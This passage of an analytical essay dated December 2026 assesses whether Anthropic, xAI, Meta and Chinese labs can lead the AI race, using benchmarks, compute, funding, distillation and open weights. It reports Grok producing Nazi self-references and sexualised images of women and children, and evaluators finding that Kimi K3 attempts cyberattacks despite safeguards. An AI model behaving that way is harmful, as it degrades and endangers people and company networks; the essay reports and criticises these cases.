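The most useful evidence would be a decision by Anthropic to give up part of its lead. If it delayed a model for months because of its own safety findings while OpenAI went ahead, that would show that "better us than them" has limits. If its own evaluators reported serious problems and it released the model on schedule, the critics would have a much stronger case. Neither has happened publicly on that scale.

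One could test whether Anthropic speeds up its rivals by comparing their release dates and spending plans before and after its major models. The June suspension is hard to use as a natural experiment because the government was restraining OpenAI at about the same time that Anthropic's best models suddenly left the market. To assess Anthropic's influence on safety, one could check whether rivals adopted methods that it developed first, and whether researchers needed a leading model to develop them.

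On present evidence, Anthropic's participation in the race probably reduces risk if the realistic alternative is a developer as careless as xAI. If the alternative is OpenAI, the difference in safety practices is small enough that even a modest acceleration of the race could cancel the benefit.

### Verdict, 5 December 2026

Anthropic is a live player. If transformative AI arrives within about two years, Anthropic is by a narrow margin the developer most likely to build it first, though its chance is probably below one half because its rivals are so close. Its models are level with OpenAI's, and its finances are much stronger. In a race of five years or more, it looks better placed than OpenAI but no better placed than Google, which owns its own chips. Anthropic's position would weaken if SpaceX gave notice in early 2027 before other capacity was ready, if senior researchers left once they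 could sell their shares, or if the government imposed another months-long restriction on Anthropic alone.

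## xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta can both afford to compete with the leaders, but in 2026 neither has produced the best overall model. In spring many commentators wrote them off. By early September both were close behind the leaders, and by November they had slipped back again. They are the hardest American developers to classify, because a fair judgment in one month has often looked foolish a few months later.

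### The argument over xAI

xAI has been in front once. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Labenz, speaking on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, called Grok 4 rough but "undeniably powerful". Labenz also thought that xAI could build data centres at least as fast as anyone, and that Musk's ability to raise money gave it a cushion closer to Google's than to OpenAI's.

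Labenz's most interesting argument is that Musk's other companies could supply xAI with training tasks. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a steady supply of difficult tasks with checkable results. Engineers at Musk's other companies, such as SpaceX, Tesla and Neuralink (which makes brain implants), solve hard problems every day. Google's engineers do too, but Labenz doubted that Google could extract usable tasks from such a sprawling organisation as easily. Someone at xAI told Labenz that the company counted this source of tasks among its advantages. Labenz also hoped that data from Neuralink's implants would help xAI design better models, though Labenz estimated that no more than a couple of dozen people had one.

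The argument about engineering problems did not convince Mowshowitz. In May 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson went further and argued that xAI should stop pretending to be a frontier developer. According to AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson thought xAI's real advantage was being the in-house supplier to SpaceX, Tesla and the social network X, and that it could not fund a race for the best model. An in-house supplier only needs models that are good enough for its owner's products, whereas Labenz looked at the same sister companies and expected their engineering problems to make xAI's models unusually good.

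The loss of staff is probably a more serious objection than either. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left by spring 2026, along with much of the technical team. Burja's account of living traditions implies that xAI could replace its chips far more easily than the people who knew why Grok 4 had worked.

### After the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?*, an article for Tesla owners, reports that the merger valued xAI at $250 billion and that xAI had more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The chip figure is well above the top of Epoch's range for the same date, so it may include chips that were not yet running.

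Thompson's point about funding soon looked weaker. By July SpaceX was renting chips to Anthropic and Google for $26 billion a year, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). That is more than the $20 billion xAI raised in its last funding round before the merger. *The Warring States Period* reports that Google alone was paying $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, and one reader of that essay calculated that this was about four times the normal price under a long contract. The rent could pay for a lot of training, though xAI can't train on chips that its rivals are using.

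xAI's models then improved quickly. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July and was its first release since SpaceX had gone public and acquired Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, whose data helped to train the model. Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", which was only slightly generous. It scored 54, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5, in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's.

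In August Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models" after additional training on SpaceX's data, Axios reported. By mid-September he rated it about equal to Claude Opus 5.0, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Opus 5 had topped Artificial Analysis's index when he made the prediction, so by his estimate Grok 4.7 had roughly reached his target. But by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Musk now hoped to match those with Grok 4.9.

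Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters, was due to finish training that same week. It was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk admitted it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. But xAI was reportedly already training Grok 5 in March, so there is some reason to doubt his dates.

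These months are a weak test of Labenz's argument about sister companies. Extra training on SpaceX's data did not put Grok 4.7 ahead, though outsiders can't tell how much data SpaceX supplied or how the model would have done without it. The big improvement in July seems to have come more from Cursor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have large coding products of their own to learn from.

### xAI's safety record

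Labenz called xAI the one company on the list of live players that was worth "shaming and stigmatizing". In January 2026 it was only beginning to adopt safety standards, Labenz said, and it reported very little about safety when it released a model. Labenz cited two incidents:

- In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 within 48 hours of a scandal in which the previous Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The launch presentation didn't mention it.
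- Around the start of 2026, X users found that they could tag Grok under photographs of women and have it undress them. Labenz says that Grok also produced sexual images of children, and that xAI apparently had nothing in place to prevent any of this.

After the second incident, an apology appeared in Grok's name, and Musk threatened to punish users who made such requests. Labenz thought Musk should first have apologised properly and promised to do better, since he owned both the platform and the AI. Nobody seemed likely to lose their job, and Labenz suspected that no one had been responsible for preventing such incidents.

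Some safety researchers would respond by joining xAI. Labenz associates this view with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, who has argued that ten committed people inside a company can make a huge difference. Labenz half believes this but doubts it would work at a company run by Musk unless Musk took the problem seriously.

Both incidents involved offensive or illegal content rather than a model escaping human control, and both predate the merger. But stopping a chatbot from undressing people in photographs is easy compared with controlling transformative AI, and there is little reason to trust a company with the harder task if it fails at the easier one. xAI also failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in summer 2026, so there is no clear sign of improvement. Skipping precautions might even help xAI release models sooner, but it could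 also deter the researchers it needs to hire as replacements.

### How Meta rebuilt its laboratory

Meta's troubles began with Llama 4, released in April 2025. Critics alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* described the aftermath as a "five alarm fire" and quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally contacting hundreds of researchers and engineers.

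In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. His new division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues regard the investment mainly as a way to hire Wang and the best members of one of his teams. Meta also spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By the end of June at least 14 researchers had reportedly joined from rivals, mostly from OpenAI. Others came later from OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

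*Why Meta Should Give Up on Superintelligence* (Palazzolo) argued that Meta had no reason to match the best models because it did not sell models to other businesses, while acknowledging that it would not want to depend on a rival's. Meta has since started selling models to other businesses. It has also had to defend its use of AI in its own products. Weiss (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Meta caused an outcry in July by letting people apply AI edits to photographs on other users' public Instagram accounts without asking permission.

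The new division released no model for nine months. In March 2026, according to Blockchain News, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed a model called Avocado because it did badly in internal tests, and the researcher Ethan Mollick concluded that the frontier was now mainly a three-way race. Less than four weeks later, Meta released Muse Spark. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) described it as the division's first model and a test of Zuckerberg's spending. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it behind only the best models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis was less impressed because Muse Spark trailed two Chinese models that anyone could download on most benchmarks. It was also the first model Meta released without open weights.

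Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. An internal memo seen by Reuters set a target of 7 gigawatts of computing capacity for the year and 14 for 2027, according to 卜's *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*. Meta is building five sites of at least a gigawatt each. One of them, Prometheus in Ohio, consists of 27 data centres on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 kilometres of each other, and the sixth is nearly 80 kilometres away.

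Distance matters because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. A signal takes up to 10 millionths of a second to cross one of Meta's computing regions, but about 500 millionths to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre. Chips would be idle much of the time if they had to wait this long at every step. Meta can therefore do the initial training within one region and spread reinforcement learning over distant sites, where copies of the model can attempt tasks separately and send back the results later.

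### "The slope, not the intercept"

On 9 July 2026, the day Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, Kan and colleagues wrote that it was "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google within six months. They conceded that the model was mediocre. SemiAnalysis's own engineers found that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing them, and none of them planned to switch to it. But the authors thought that Meta's "slope" mattered more than its "intercept", meaning its rate of improvement more than its present level. (SemiAnalysis seems to have dropped the sentence about Google from the free part of the article within a day, while keeping the rest of the argument.)

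They expected Meta to be the only large technology company with first-rate data, staff and compute. Data was its newest advantage. In late May Meta had assigned about 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement-learning tasks full time, and it had begun recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Recordings of real office work help developers write realistic tasks and decide how to grade the results.

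At 40 hours a week, 3,000 engineers would contribute about 1.6 million hours a quarter. Mercor, one of the largest firms that sell such data, logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026. Mechanize, another supplier, pays its engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, which comes to nearly $8,000 a task. AI developers pay upwards of $5,000 for a decent one. If Meta's costs are similar, it gains mainly by owning tasks that its rivals can't buy. The work also hurts morale, which *The Warring States Period* describes as at a historic low, with employees feeling "drafted" to produce training data.

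SemiAnalysis projected that Meta would overtake both OpenAI and Anthropic in compute by the end of 2026, partly because Meta has no large cloud business competing for its chips. But Meta uses many of those chips to choose posts and generate advertisements. Counting only the sites it assigns to Meta's AI laboratory, SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta's training compute was about level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

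Artificial Analysis's index provides a check on the forecast, but its scores are comparable only within a row of the table below, because the firm changed the tests several times during the year. Muse Spark's score fell from 52 in April to 43 in July, although the model had not changed.

| Date (2026) | Best model | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 50 or less |
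| 2 September | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 61 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 59 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Mid-October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 56 (Muse Wonder Full) | 53 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| 27 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 50 or less | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Meta was ahead of Google on this measure within days of the forecast, so Kan and colleagues presumably had a broader comparison in mind. Meta then improved as fast as they had hoped. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), subtitled "Meta reaches the frontier", shows Meta gaining eight points in eight weeks while the best score rose by four. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among all developers and Google seventh. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at Prometheus, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026)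 reported that Muse Wonder Full beat both GPT-6 Astra and Google's new model.

Two weeks later Meta's lead over Google had disappeared. In a new version of Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50 points. Meta's and xAI's models therefore scored 50 or less, assuming that Artificial Analysis had tested Muse Wonder Full, which only subscribers to Meta's coding product could use. The most likely explanation is the change in tests. The new version dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Meta had made some of its largest gains, and added harder tests of coding and science. It may also be harder to train for, because more than half of it relies on questions or answers that developers can't see in advance.

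The forecast runs until 9 January 2027. Meta was ahead for about three months, but as of 5 December the forecast looks wrong because Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by mid-November. SemiAnalysis judged Meta's rate of improvement well but misjudged Google's. Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its smaller Flash class, and then Artificial Analysis scored Argon 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google was already training Gemini 4 in July, when SemiAnalysis thought the company had faded.

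### How far behind, and when

Estimates of the two companies' lags in 2026 come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Spring | August to early September | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 to 7 months | About 2 months (Grok 4.6) | At least 3 to 4 months, if Musk is right about Grok 5 |
| Meta | Over 19 months in February, about 5 in April | Just under 3 months (Muse Spark 1.3) | At least 7 weeks, judging by Muse Wonder Full |

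The spring figures for xAI are competing estimates by outside observers. The spring figures for Meta are its gap on Epoch's index converted into months, assuming that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The late-summer figures are the time since Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, became the first model to reach the same level on Artificial Analysis's index. The November figure for xAI is the time it would need to catch up with one model, Claude Opus 5.5. That model was on the market by mid-October, so xAI will have needed at least three to four months if Grok 5 passes it in January or February. Meta's November figure is the time since Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full. It is a minimum, and the later version of the index suggests a longer lag.

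Part of the movement comes from the choice of index. In July Grok 4.5 was more than eight points, or about seven months, behind on Epoch's index, while Artificial Analysis ranked it above every Google model. Epoch's index may give more weight to mathematics, at which Grok 4.5 was comparatively weak. Using Epoch for July and Artificial Analysis for August would make xAI appear to gain five months in five weeks, but much of that gain would come from switching indexes.

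Meta's apparent lag shrank by more than a year when it released Muse Spark, its first model in twelve months. In February, the lag accurately reflected what Meta was selling but gave almost no indication of what it could build. A long gap between releases can also mean that a laboratory is failing, and outsiders could not easily have told whether Meta was.

The people who wrote off xAI and Meta in spring were mostly right about their models at the time, but wrong to treat a bad year as permanent. Both companies still had the chips, the money and an owner determined to try again. The announcements of a comeback turned out to be nearly as mistaken. A developer is out of the race when it can't make another serious attempt or no longer wants to. SemiAnalysis suggests some useful signs of this for Meta, such as signing a long contract to sell its compute with no right to take it back, closing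 the division that writes training tasks, or losing its top researchers.

Returning to near the frontier is still much easier than taking the lead. Both companies reached a level that Anthropic had reached two or three months earlier, and neither surpassed it. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind in performance and development. Suppose, with invented lags, that OpenAI and Anthropic are tied, Google is two months behind, and xAI and Meta are each four months behind. Under the earlier model, with errors of nine months and a correlation of 0.8 between developers, xAI and Meta would each come first about 8% of the time, a small chance that someone planning for transformative AI would be unwise to ignore.

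### Verdicts, 5 December 2026

xAI is a live player, but only just. It can pay for several more attempts and has shown that it can catch up quickly. Against that, it has lost its founding team, rents much of its best hardware to its rivals and keeps missing its own targets. Its safety record is a reason to keep watching it, because a victory by xAI would probably be more dangerous than one by any of the three leading developers. If Grok 5 has not appeared by March 2027, or appears and is still months behind, xAI should come off the list unless SpaceX takes back the chips it rents out.

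Meta is a live player with a somewhat better chance than xAI, but a worse one than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. It keeps more of its compute for itself than xAI does, has hired more proven researchers, and released a better model almost every month from July to October. Its chances depend heavily on whether Zuckerberg is willing to keep spending. They would improve if its next model did as well on new, private tests as Muse Wonder Full did on the old ones.

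## The leading Chinese developers

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and they have stayed within months of the American leaders with a small fraction of the Americans' revenue. But they have never led, and every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. A company can follow closely for years without much chance of coming first, so it matters how these developers keep up as well as how far behind they are.

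The strongest of them in late 2026 were:

- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. It previewed V4 in April and fully released V4 Pro in August. The later models that DeepSeek lists are smaller, though it claims that one of them, V4.1 Flash, beats its Chinese rivals' flagships on several tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that announced Kimi K3 in July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) noted rumours in October that K3.1 was close.
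- Alibaba, the shopping and cloud company, which previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 in July, according to Tunguz (2026). Apple has since agreed to build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, as Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026) reports.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June and had followed it with GLM-5.3 by September. It is on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.
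- Xiaomi, the phone maker, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index on 20 October.

The leading developer in China changes every few months. When Moonshot overtook DeepSeek in November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already saw growing depth in the Chinese industry. China's position therefore doesn't depend on any single company, but its chips and researchers are spread over at least half a dozen companies.

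### Measurements of the lag

Some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that China had closed the gap with the US. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that the model scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's cushion "may have collapsed". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

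Government evaluators mostly find a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on cybersecurity. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on AISI's 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier.

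| Who measured | Chinese models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023–2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |

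The press often gives the gap with the US as a percentage, which makes it sound negligible but means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scores 158, only 3% below Claude Fable 5's 163, but the best score takes about four months to rise by five points.

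The gap has probably grown since July. OpenAI and Anthropic released several stronger models in the autumn, and on Artificial Analysis's revised index of 27 October every Chinese model scored at least eight points below the top model, though the index's new tests may explain part of that difference. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

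### Why public benchmarks understate it

According to CAISI, the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported made V4 Pro look only two months behind. CAISI's own results show where the other six months come from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
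| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Easy tests hide differences in ability. CAISI's statistical model, which resembles Epoch's, sets the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task at σ(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good on any task. If a task is hard enough that V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On an easier task where V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time,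 GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, so the two would look about equal.

Developers can also train for familiar tests and choose which results to publish. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 tested vision or tool use, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. On Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

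Long tasks widen the gap further because errors accumulate. In July the two governments' evaluators tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best models in six or seven. If the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, K3 would need to be about 93% reliable at each step to finish 10% of the time. A model that finished 65% of the time would need to be 98.7% reliable, so a test of single steps would show a difference of less than six percentage points.

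### Labenz's explanation

In January 2026, Labenz tried the latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek on scanned forms from car sales. Claude Opus 4.5 read the forms correctly, and Gemini 3 was nearly perfect but sometimes reported a box as ticked because that answer seemed likely. The Chinese models were "nowhere close". Some returned about a fifth of the form, and others returned made-up information.

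On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz blamed the failures of Chinese models more on a shortage of customers than on a shortage of talent. He argued that export controls leave Chinese companies with too few chips to serve customers on the American scale, so they hear less about where their models fail and earn less to pay for staff who could collect data and fix the problems. These failures appear on unusual documents rather than on standard benchmarks.

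The explanation is plausible, though the test covers only one task and uses models that are now old. The test also depended on reading images, which DeepSeek's main models seem to have handled natively only since September. The revenue figures support Labenz's view. Six leading Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch research described in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Revenue understates how many people use Chinese models, since they are cheap and anyone can run the open ones. But people who run a model on their own machines don't send data on its failures back to the developer.

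### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. One of them, the H20, does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has fast memory, so it is poor for training models but quite good for running finished ones. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, when the US government began to require licences. The government relented that summer, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more memory, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Labenz favours more trade in chips but thought the United States had given up leverage for almost nothing.

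Permission to sell doesn't guarantee large deliveries. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. Money is also a constraint. Matching the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had in December 2025 would cost about $52 billion at an assumed $30,000 per H200, nearly five times what those six Chinese companies earn from AI in a year. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have other income. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan from investors led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That is about $15 billion, an amount of cash that OpenAI expects to use up in about three months.

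Chinese developers have three other sources of chips:

- Domestic production. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory needed to make such chips, so China has found it harder to produce them in quantity than to design them.
- Renting abroad. The export rules mainly covered shipments, and by late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in South-East Asian data centres. Labenz likes a proposal by the forecaster Peter Wildeford to rent chips to China but not sell them. Chinese companies could then use the chips, but the United States could withdraw them in a conflict.
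- Smuggling. For the fifteen months to June 2025, Chinese trade figures show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysian figures show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart notes that this does not prove diversion. At $30,000 a chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, or 6% of OpenAI's fleet.

Efficient models partly make up for the chip shortage. Epoch estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run between 30 and 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company running V4 Pro on a thirtieth of the chips could therefore run about as many agents as a rival running Fable 5, though weaker ones. This helps most with work that many mediocre agents can do. Training a better model still takes a lot of compute, and American developers can adopt DeepSeek's efficient designs because it publishes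 them.

### Distillation

A developer that uses distillation can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, which provides a training signal even where there is no answer to copy. Developers routinely distil their own large models into ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

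Anthropic made accusations of distillation in February and June 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank that campaigns for American leadership in technology, collects the figures. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It counted a total of about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in February.

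The Alibaba exchanges took place over about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged around 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect. This low rate also makes the count harder to interpret. Much of this traffic passes through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and SCSP accepts that some of their customers may simply want to use Claude.

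In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers answered an earlier version of the charge by telling the reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that the company's R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. They acknowledged that R1's training data came from the web and so included some AI-generated text. Chinese companies can also reasonably point out that they have published a good deal of original engineering that distillation can't explain. SCSP itself recognises "genuine Chinese engineering gains" and says benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

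Distillation seems to explain only part of Chinese models' performance. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot took about a quarter as much from Claude as MiniMax did, yet Moonshot built a much stronger model. Zhipu, which had the best Chinese model in June, is not among the four companies in SCSP's count. But distillation might also explain some of the weaknesses in Chinese models. The Decoder suggests this about K3's poor results at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The public versions of those American models have safeguards against such requests, so outsiders would have had few good examples to copy.

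### Following and leading

Distillation can't directly teach a model to do something its teacher cannot do. A follower may still overtake the leader, because a model that occasionally succeeds at tasks with checkable answers can improve through reinforcement learning on them. At that point the follower needs as much compute and as many good tasks as any other developer at the frontier, and the methods that saved it money while it was catching up no longer help much.

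Forecasts have the same problem. scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. By the first measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the second, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it in April. On Epoch's index, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, about as many as OpenAI and fewer than Anthropic, so it would never catch up if those rates continued. Trends on Artificial Analysis's index do put Chinese models ahead in late 2027, but scaling01 thinks that index gives too much weight to short coding and agent tasks.

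Suppose we add one Chinese developer to the earlier illustration with five American companies. It comes first about 2% of the time if it is seven months behind the two leaders, and about 7% of the time if it is four months behind. If we instead add four Chinese developers, each seven months behind, one of them comes first about 6% of the time.

These figures could be too low if a Chinese laboratory found a better method, and several have done original work. DeepSeek was among the first to release a reasoning model after OpenAI, and Interconnects notes that it did so before many American companies. Moonshot built K3 around a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier word, which makes long texts expensive to process, while Moonshot's version mostly updates a summary of fixed size. So far these inventions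 have mainly made good models cheaper, and other companies can read about them. An idea that let models do things no current model can, and stayed secret for a year, would be much more valuable.

The Chinese state might also pool its companies' compute. If four companies with equal fleets combined them, the new laboratory would have four times as many chips as each company had before. OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year, so pooling would bring a one-time gain equal to about fifteen months of growth at that rate. This might still not be enough, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all other owners, Chinese or not, shared the remaining 29%. Chips of different makes would be awkward to use together, and rival teams might work badly under one management. Beijing has shown that it will intervene, for example by blocking Meta's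 purchase of the start-up Manus, but running a merged laboratory is far harder than stopping a sale.

A slowdown among the leaders would help Chinese developers more reliably. If American models stopped improving, a Chinese developer that stayed on its present trend would catch up in under a year. I see no technical sign of a slowdown, and Epoch reported in October that the rise in its index "continues unabated". A slowdown imposed by law is more likely. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models while the legal position was unclear. An American pause that lasted a year and didn't bind China could put a Chinese developer ahead.

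### Open weights

A developer that never leads can still make another developer's lead less useful by publishing its model's weights, which neither it nor any government can then take back. If a leader's model becomes dangerous and an open model matches it seven months later, the world has seven months to prepare, however careful the leader is. K3 already shows the problem on a small scale. The government evaluators found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies without human help once it had access to their networks.

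Open models also put pressure on the leaders' prices. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, by as much as 53%. Tunguz describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead, then open ones copy them at a lower price. This pressure could leave American companies with less profit to spend on research, or push them to move faster. American developers also build on Chinese work. Nvidia, for example, has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own.

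Chinese companies may not always publish their best models. In October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert think people overreacted to the proposal, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. But they note that the government could later use the same system for tighter control. If a Chinese company stopped publishing just as its models reached the front, outsiders would lose their best evidence of its progress.

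### Verdict, 5 December 2026

If transformative AI arrives within about two years, the Chinese developers are close followers rather than live players. The best of them is probably six to nine months behind on difficult work, and the methods that have kept it that close probably won't carry it past OpenAI or Anthropic in that time. In a race of five years or more, DeepSeek probably qualifies for its research and Alibaba for its money and data centres. Reasons to revise this judgment would include a Chinese model taking first place on a private test of long tasks, a merger of several companies' compute, or a long pause that bound only American developers. Anyone planning for misuse of AI should already take Chinese open-weight models into account, whoever builds transformative AI first.

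## Microsoft and the new research labs

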